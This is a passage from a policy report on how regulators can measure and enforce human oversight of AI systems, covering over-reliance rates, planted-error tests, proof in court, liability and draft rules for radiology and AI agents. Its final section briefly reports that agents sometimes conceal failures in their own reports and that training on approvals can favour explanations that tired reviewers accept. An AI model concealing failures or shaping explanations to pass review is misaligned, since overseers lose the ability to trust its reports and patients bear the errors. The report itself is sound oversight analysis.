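| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Errors remaining | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A leaves no errors and B leaves 100, twice as many as C, who overrode nothing. If the office set a target of 5% overrides, C could meet it by making the same overrides as B, which would double C's errors.

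Auditors do use agreement rates. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could reflect justified trust or uncritical approval, and A and B also agree with the system 95% of the time.

The figure becomes informative once the auditor also knows how often the system is wrong. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases and reviewers override a share *r*, then even if every override was justified,

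*a* ≥ 1 − *r*/*e*.

If, for example, 20% of a system's recommendations were wrong and officers overrode only 5% of all recommendations, they must have accepted at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. An override rate well below the known error rate is therefore strong evidence of over-reliance. A higher rate does not prove that reviewers caught the errors, because they may have overridden correct recommendations instead.

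A single average can also hide over-reliance in the decisions that matter most. ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, a page from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. A regulator should therefore ask for separate over-reliance rates for acceptances and rejections.

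Recording a reviewer's answer before she sees the system's output helps separate the system's influence from her own mistakes. Suppose a radiologist marks 1,000 scans as clear or suspicious before she sees the software's reading, and the software gets 50 wrong. On eight of those 50, she had already made the same mistake. She disagreed with the software on the other 42, but switched to its wrong answer on 12. She accepted 20 of the 50 wrong readings, or 40%, but she switched to the software's wrong answer on only 12 of the 42 disagreements, or 29%. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated over-reliance the second way, from disagreements only. The 29% is fairer for judging the software's design, but a health authority concerned with patients should use the 40%, because all 20 mistakes reach them.

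If she also disagreed with 100 correct readings and switched on 80 of them, her overall switch rate would be 92 of 142 disagreements, or 65%. An inspector could easily mistake that for over-reliance, even though 80 of the 92 switches corrected her errors.

Nobody has established a normal over-reliance rate for professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI. Most measures also treat each output as simply right or wrong. But a chatbot's draft letter may be sound except for one invented date and one misleading sentence, and a reviewer may correct only the date. For such work, a regulator could count the false statements that remain after review.

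### Trust questionnaires and chat logs

Asking reviewers how much they trust a system is easier than finding out which errors they missed, but their answers can be misleading. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud as they judged answers from AI and from people. The students doubted the AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily, so a trust survey would have made them look cautious. The researchers attribute this reliance partly to social factors, such as that approaching a human expert can be harder than asking a machine.

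Trust ratings have some value, since the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. But those doctors had no reason to adjust their answers, whereas staff who fill in an annual questionnaire from their employer can guess which answers the employer would like to show a regulator.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations, cautions that chatbot logs show what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If a doctor types "thanks" after asking about a dose, the log does not show whether the doctor then checked the dose in a reference book or prescribed it at once.

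### Planted errors

Airport security already tests screeners with planted cases. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately tells her it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require such a system, and a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training.

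People who review an accurate AI face a similar difficulty to baggage screeners, because the errors they are looking for are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to raise an alarm. Planting images of threats makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real work.

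The Dutch data protection authority suggested the same approach for automated decisions in its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention*. In what it calls "mystery shopping", an organisation repeatedly introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether assessors notice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar exercises and argues that they should become standard practice. The paper defines people as over-reliant only if they would have decided better without the AI, which is narrower than the usual definition. To apply it, an organisation also needs to know how its reviewers perform unaided.

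Chance makes small tests unreliable. If a hospital plants 50 errors and its radiologists catch 30, or 60%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72% (the 95% confidence interval). If the law required a catch rate of 70%, a hospital whose true rate was exactly 70% would still catch 30 or fewer in about one such test in twelve.

The regulator could penalise a hospital only when the whole interval lies below 70%, which means 28 catches or fewer. That protects compliant hospitals, but a hospital with a true rate of 60% would avoid a penalty about two times in three. If a hospital catches 300 of 500 planted errors, the interval narrows to roughly 56% to 64%, and the hospital clearly fails. Testing ten radiologists on 50 planted errors each would supply the 500. So a regulator can enforce a fairly tight threshold against a hospital, but it should not discipline one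 radiologist over a single test of 50.

A catch rate is also meaningless without the under-reliance rate, because a radiologist who rejected every reading would catch all 50 planted errors. The test therefore has to include correct readings with known answers, and the hospital has to report how many of those the radiologist overturned.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. A reviewer who notices a knee report attached to a chest scan may still miss a small tumour that the software overlooked. The system's own past mistakes would make the best test cases. Some should be scans that show a known tumour but are labelled "clear", because otherwise the test covers only false alarms. The software must also reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that no one acts on a false result.

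Planting too many errors would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If the software gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong and the hospital adds 50 planted errors, mistakes become more than three times as frequent, and the radiologist will probably grow more alert. Adding only ten per 1,000 raises the frequency from 2% to about 3%, but the hospital then needs 5,000 scans to collect 50 results. The extra alertness is a benefit if the programme runs all year, but if it runs only for the week before an inspection, the result will make the hospital look better than it normally is.

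*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On that view, oversight requires people to both detect errors and intervene effectively, so even when the catch rate is good, an inspector should also follow some overrides through to the final decision.

### What counts as proof

A supervisor can order tests, but an authority that has to prove a past breach may have only the records. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this problem under the AI Act, where a breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine. Article 14 concerns awareness of automation bias. Awareness is an inner state, but courts infer inner states from outward facts, as when they establish intent in a criminal trial.

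On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the outward facts here would be biased decisions, but one decision will rarely be enough. A reviewer who accepts only one in five wrong outputs is fairly careful by the standards of the experiments described earlier, so a single miss is consistent with careful work. She might also have made the same mistake without the AI.

Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments that cover many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating a workplace for such an experiment would be too slow and expensive for a court case. The reviewers would also know why they were there, which might change how they behave. A standardised test of automation bias could cost less, but none is available yet. Such a test might also be a poor guide to behaviour, since psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to detect unconscious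 bias, predicts what people do.

In many decisions, people also disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider treats it as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the output fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider the process fair. Inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%, so a group of 20 can prove little. The provider's figure also doesn't bind the reviewer, who has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that court cases have no independent standard, because only another legal procedure can decide whether a judgment was correct.

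A regulator can measure the system's influence without knowing the right answer. It could give the same difficult test files to two groups of officials and have the system recommend approval to one group and refusal to the other. If 70% of the first group approve and 40% of the second do, the recommendation alone changed about 30 decisions in every 100. The officials had some reason to give weight to the advice, so the law would have to set a limit on that influence. The method is suitable only for test files, since a random recommendation would be indefensible in a real case.

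For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable way to prove automation bias in court. An expert would examine the conditions in which reviewers worked, including what the organisation told them about the bias and whether time stamps suggest inattention. This depends on good records, so the AI Act's duties on documentation, record-keeping and transparency matter more for enforcement than they may seem.

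Expert testimony is better at showing that an arrangement encourages over-reliance than that over-reliance caused a particular error. If a radiologist had 29 seconds per scan, an expert can call her oversight inadequate but cannot say whether four minutes would have prevented a particular missed tumour. That testimony may be enough to fine the hospital, but a patient suing for damages will probably need stronger evidence of causation.

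The choice of expert could also affect the outcome. The CJEU relies heavily on what the parties submit, and in cases where the science was uncertain, it has considered experts' credentials and fields, and whether they work for public or private institutions. Companies hold the logs and can pay for experts, so regulators need access to the logs and to researchers without industry funding.

### Checklists or tests

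*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance before any court case. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the organisation has trained reviewers and told them about their tendency to over-trust AI, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the reviewers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

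Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules, but an organisation can meet every item on one while its reviewers approve everything. Auditors would also struggle to write a complete list, because the relevant conditions range from a reviewer's skills to the maximum length of a shift. Tests measure what reviewers do, but planning them and interpreting the results requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and they may become outdated when the software or the staff change.

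Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing only where it does not give a clear enough answer. That would save money, but it would never lead to a test of the most worrying kind of organisation, one with a perfect checklist and inattentive reviewers. Regulators could reach such organisations by also testing some at random.

They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. Small firms, by contrast, may put off using AI because they cannot tell what the law requires. The testing sub-clause in the draft standard prEN 18229-3 could help with both problems if it is specific enough.

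A sector rule could simplify proof by requiring hospitals to run the test. The authority would then have to show only that the hospital ran no test or did nothing about a bad result, without having to prove anyone's state of mind.

### Who should test, and when

Providers control the design and should test for over-reliance before sale. Deployers control the staffing and should run their own tests before they rely on their reviewers as a safeguard. The Dutch authority recommends testing with assessors before deployment, including testing how much time they need.

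Tests before deployment become less useful as systems do more on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take in advance, and that reliable testing over many steps is too expensive for most deployers. Reviewers may also grow careless after months of correct outputs, which a test in their first week cannot detect. A deployer should therefore repeat the test at intervals and after every significant update.

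Checking a sample of past decisions cannot replace planting errors, because the sample may contain too few wrong outputs to estimate how often reviewers catch them. The EDPS gives 10% of logged decisions as an example of a sample rate. At that rate, if the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about five wrong outputs, and the auditor would have to decide all 100 cases again to find them. The sample is still useful for finding types of error that nobody thought to plant. The EDPS advises reviewing more decisions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also notes that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

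A deployer that sets its own test has an incentive to make it easy. An outside body could instead choose the planted cases and keep them secret, while the hospital's software inserts them into ordinary work. Regulators could share the cost by maintaining a common collection of cases for each type of task, though they would need to replace the cases regularly as reviewers came to recognise them.

Reviewers may also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Participants in a laboratory test expect mistakes, so they probably catch more of them than they would at work. Planting unannounced errors in ordinary work reduces this problem, but staff will soon hear about the programme. Some may then start rejecting anything unusual, which would show up in the hospital's under-reliance rate.

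Monitoring can also make people more likely to follow the system. Polish job centre staff had a handbook stating that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely departed from the algorithm because they feared punishment. The Dutch authority, which reports this case, warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm, but says organisations can prevent this through how they conduct and explain the monitoring. One way is to examine agreements as closely as overrides, so that approving an output is no safer for the reviewer than rejecting it.

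## What makes a sector rule hard to draft?

If a test with planted errors shows that a hospital's radiologists miss most of the software's mistakes, however well the hospital trains them, the regulator has to decide whether to require their review at all. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that lawmakers usually skip this question because they assume that review works.

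### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on the oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which he finds most research contradicts. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and so lock up more people. Green points out that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them.

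Green also argues that human oversight policies do harm by making poor systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can't improve sentencing unless it is allowed to change some sentences. The court could answer that a score may be one factor among many, but nobody can check how much weight a judge gave it, and judges themselves may not know.

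Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before adopting it, rather than simply remove the human. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. The evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the city council's approval.

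### Replies to Green

Green's evidence is strongest where the algorithm is better than the person. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI did even better when they worked with it. It also matters what oversight has to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates three levels: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and producing better results together than either the person or the AI alone. Evidence that people and AI fail to reach the third level does not prove that people cannot take over in an emergency, although the Volvo experiments suggest that taking over is also difficult.

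In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts Green's demand for proof where a clear benchmark exists, such as deaths and injuries. He doubts that it works as well for fundamental rights, because people would first have to agree on what a fair outcome is. A hospital can count missed tumours, but a welfare office asked to prove that its reviewers decide fairly may produce an impressive number without settling whether the decisions are fair.

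Requiring proof before adoption also takes time, and the old practice continues in the meantime. In the hospital example, a rule that kept the better software out because the radiologist reviews badly would hurt patients, who are better off with it even if nobody checks it. Green's scheme need not do that, because it allows decisions to be mainly automated where an algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion. It would, however, stop the hospital from claiming that the radiologist is the safeguard.

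Others want to keep oversight but regulate it differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will affect each other. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person, the software and their working arrangement as one system. While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory tests of human oversight, which the adopted Article 14 does not require.

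### Who takes the blame

An oversight rule that does not prevent errors can still determine who is held responsible for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest the machine to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology. One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank and got it wrong. They did make mistakes, but early headlines blamed human error, with little mention of the control room or the managers who had put off repairs.

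Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly warns that if a chatbot recommends a medicine that is dangerous for a particular patient, the hospital will blame the nurse who did not catch the error.

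Experiments suggest that people readily assign blame this way. Participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) held the human member of a human-AI team more responsible for a shared error, even when they were that human. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. They then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and had to divide the fault among the company that deployed it, the user and the victim. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. In states that bar compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, shifting one percentage point of fault to a victim could leave that victim with no compensation.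 Each juror read short written scenarios and decided alone, so a real jury that hears evidence and deliberates may do better.

A reviewer who could have prevented an error can fairly be blamed for it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Employers largely control the first two and can weaken the third with exhausting shifts. Blame may also fail to motivate people who don't meet these conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

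### Moving liability to the employer and the developer

A court that wants to divide blame fairly needs to know why the reviewer followed the system. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, distinguish reviewers who never look at available evidence against the system's advice from those who see it and defer anyway. They consider the first plausibly negligent and the second a troubling surrender of judgement. They also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. A radiologist who errs because she has only 29 seconds per scan may therefore not be showing automation bias, and her employer would be responsible for the workload.

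In a 1992 simulator experiment, an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who received it, 75% shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. If most trained people make the same mistake with one design, the design is a better target for the law than any one of them.

*Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) examines when an employer should pay for harm caused by decisions its staff make with AI. Under German law, an enterprise must choose, instruct and supervise both its staff and its technical devices, and coordinate how they work together. It has to take measures that are "possible" and "reasonable", and Mayrhofer uses research on over-reliance and algorithm aversion to work out which measures those are. Being able to sue the enterprise also helps victims, because a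 hospital is easier to identify than the person who approved a reading and usually has more money. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025, so liability still depends heavily on national law. French law, for example, is stricter towards enterprises than German law.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, would give the deployer a duty to design the collaboration, the developer a duty to prove that the system is robust, and both a duty to monitor it. Htin starts from the Learned Hand formula, which American courts use to judge negligence. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

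*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a second reading of a scan costs $20 and prevents a loss of $500,000 once in 1,000 scans. The expected saving is $500 per scan, so a hospital that skips the second reading is negligent. But hospitals cannot apply the formula without knowing *P*, the probability that a second reading prevents a loss, and those that never test their reviewers do not know it. Htin adds that if software detects patterns no human eye can see, the cost of checking it becomes practically infinite, so a duty to check would be meaningless.

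Htin therefore wants courts to presume that the developer was negligent when a harm cannot be explained, unless the developer followed a recognised standard. This would help victims, particularly in the United States, where they have few legal options against companies that develop unsafe AI products, according to Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop*. The weak point is the defence, because a developer could produce complete paperwork for a system that misleads everyone who uses it.

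In discrimination suits over important decisions that automated systems influenced, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for generative AI, under which anyone who deployed or used it without reasonable care could have to pay the victim's full damages, even if others shared the fault. That would protect victims, but a rule for workplaces should exempt employees. Otherwise, a nurse could owe the full damages for harm involving a chatbot her hospital chose.

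### Three drafts of one rule

Liability applies after the harm, so a regulator still has to tell hospitals what to do beforehand. The draft rules below were written for this report, not proposed by any regulator, and the working times are assumptions. A hospital uses the better software from the earlier example, which gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. Its radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan alone and one minute to check the software's result properly, so 1,000 scans take about 67 hours without the software and 17 hours with it.

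A first draft of a rule might say, "A radiologist must review every output." If a hospital gives her one eight-hour day to review 1,000 scans, she could approve nearly everything, catch one of the software's 20 errors and still comply fully. The regulator could require her to spend a minute on each scan, but she could leave a scan open while she answers emails. The rule also misses errors of omission because it covers only outputs, so she need not open a scan that the software did not flag. And when a patient sues, the hospital can use her signature to shift the blame to her.

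**The second draft is "The radiologist must record her own reading before she sees the software's."** Cognitive forcing on every scan takes at least the 67 hours she would need without the software, so the hospital has little reason to buy it. Token entries can also look accurate. If 40 of the 1,000 scans show a tumour, as in the example on thresholds, a radiologist who types "clear" every time will be right 96% of the time. An inspector would have to check how many of the 40 tumours she had marked before seeing the software's reading.

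**Draft three** reads, "Reviewers must catch at least 70% of planted errors." This measures results and lets the hospital decide how to achieve them, but small samples make the measurement unreliable. A clinic that reads 2,000 scans a year and plants ten errors per 1,000 would need 25 years to collect the 500 results that give a reasonably narrow margin of error. Hospitals can also train reviewers mainly on the kinds of errors they plant. Suppose every planted error is a missed lung tumour, and radiologists learn to catch 85% of those but only 20% of other errors. If half of real errors are of other kinds, the radiologists catch about 53% of real errors and still pass. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that an employer could reuse such data to rate its staff.

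### A combination and its cost

Each draft fails differently, so parts of them can cover for one another. A combined rule could contain these duties:

- Before adoption, the hospital tests whether its radiologists, at the planned pace, make fewer errors with the software than without it, and publishes the result.
- Radiologists record their own reading first on a random tenth of scans, including scans that the software marks as clear.
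- An outside body plants ten wrong and ten correct readings with known answers per 1,000 scans, all year round, and the hospital reports how often its radiologists judged each kind correctly.
- If the results fall clearly below those of the first test, the hospital has to reduce the caseload or suspend the software. It may not discipline a radiologist on the basis of her score alone.
- The provider builds in the functions that hide readings and insert test cases, and announces updates in advance.

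For 1,000 scans, the radiologist spends 1,000 minutes on ordinary checks, 400 on first readings and 20 on test cases. The total is about 24 hours, 42% more than ordinary checks alone but roughly a third of the time she would need without the software. Someone also has to pay for the initial test and for a stock of cases that nobody can memorise. If the hospital pays the outside body directly, that body has a reason to choose easy cases. Laux suggests rotating auditors for this reason, but admits that rotation loses experience.

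This money buys limited direct protection, because the random tenth will include only about two of the software's 20 errors. The sample is more useful for detecting when the software gets worse. If a new scanner causes the software's errors to rise from 20 to 50 per 1,000, a sample of 500 scans will contain about 25 errors instead of ten, and the extra disagreements will give a safety officer a reason to investigate. The radiologists' own mistakes will make the increase harder to detect, so a slow decline could take months to show. On the other nine-tenths of scans, patients depend mainly on the software's accuracy and a one-minute check, and the hospital should tell them so.

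### Where the combination could still fail

Companies can try to escape a sector rule by describing their product as decision support. Green reports that the Austrian employment service praised the objectivity of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, but called it a "second opinion" when critics objected. The AI Act's exemption in Article 6(3) has a similar weakness because it depends largely on what the provider intends. A rule for radiology could instead cover any software that shows the radiologist a finding, score or priority based on the scan before she signs the report. This would include software that only sorts the queue, since a scan showing a tumour may wait for days if it is placed at the bottom. The rule would also burden some harmless products, which the regulator could exempt after testing whether their output changes decisions.

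Overcorrection is the opposite risk. A hospital that fears a bad catch rate may train its radiologists to reject too many readings. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding to Article 14 that people should not interfere if this would increase risks or make the system perform worse, but the adopted article leaves that out. The instruction would have been useless to a radiologist, who cannot know beforehand which of her corrections will be wrong. Test results can show this afterwards, which is why the combination also counts wrongly rejected readings. If those outnumber the errors caught, the remedy may be less review, which some financial regulators are already considering for decisions made at scale.

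Numbers in a rule go out of date quickly. If next year's software makes five errors per 1,000 scans, a test that plants ten per 1,000 will have twice as many planted errors as real ones and will no longer resemble the work. According to Htin, who wants negligence law to adopt the idea, the FDA lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance if they describe how they will validate each one. A sector rule could require such a plan to include a new test of the reviewers. The statute would then contain only the duty to test, and the regulator could revise the figures in guidance.

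One product can also have several regulators. If a device authority, a hospital inspectorate and a data protection authority each define over-reliance for themselves, the same results could give an over-reliance rate of 40% under one definition and 29% under another, as in the earlier example of first readings. One authority should define the test and the others should accept its result, but getting them to give up that control may be harder than arranging the test.

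Small organisations will find it hard to test for over-trust. A clinic with 2,000 scans a year cannot run an experiment before adoption or measure over-trust reliably. Exempting small clinics would save money, but it would leave patients least protected where a radiologist may have no colleague to ask. The provider could instead pool test cases across its small customers, and a shared team could do the independent readings remotely. Pooled results would show whether the software misleads radiologists in general, but they could not reveal a bad roster at one clinic, so an inspector would still have to check for that.

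### When the system acts instead of advising

The combined rule assumes one output per scan and a person who decides what to do with it, but an AI agent acts by itself. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to book follow-up scans, order blood tests and write to patients, taking about 15 actions for each of 1,000 patients. A clerk who took five seconds to approve each action would need about 21 hours to approve them all. If the agent gets 99.5% of its actions right and its mistakes are independent, the clerk will see an average of one mistake in every 200 approvals, and about 70 patients will have at least one mistake in their care.

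*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) explains why more diligence will not fix this. The clerk has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the information she needs is spread across several places and may change before she has read it. After enough requests, she approves by habit. Agents also sometimes conceal failures in their own reports. If the developer then trains the system on users' approvals, the training rewards explanations that a tired person accepts quickly, and errors become harder to see.

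*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents outpace their reviewers "oversight saturation", and warns that it can last a long time before any visible failure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Hiring more reviewers helps only until the organisation adds more agents, which is much cheaper than hiring.

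Activity is a poor sign that oversight works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so an inspector reading their logs would have thought them busy and careful, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects far more often on some than on others.

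Mitchell and her colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval, grouping related actions for review, and having machines do the checks that need no judgement. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly proposes that routine work proceed within declared limits and that a person review irreversible or high-stakes actions. In the hospital, the agent could book scans freely but need approval to cancel one.

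These limits do not catch errors of omission, such as a follow-up scan that the agent never books. A simple program could compare the number of follow-ups recommended in reports with the number booked and list the gaps for the clerk. A rule for agents should require this kind of check wherever a missing action can hurt someone. It should also make the manager who sets the limits responsible for them, since a badly chosen limit repeats the same mistake for every patient.

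Mitchell and her colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because agents act rather than return results for the user to judge, and because agents are improving faster than people can adjust. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work for long periods. A regulator who sets limits for agents today has to extrapolate from experiments with single answers, which is a good reason to give the rule an expiry date.
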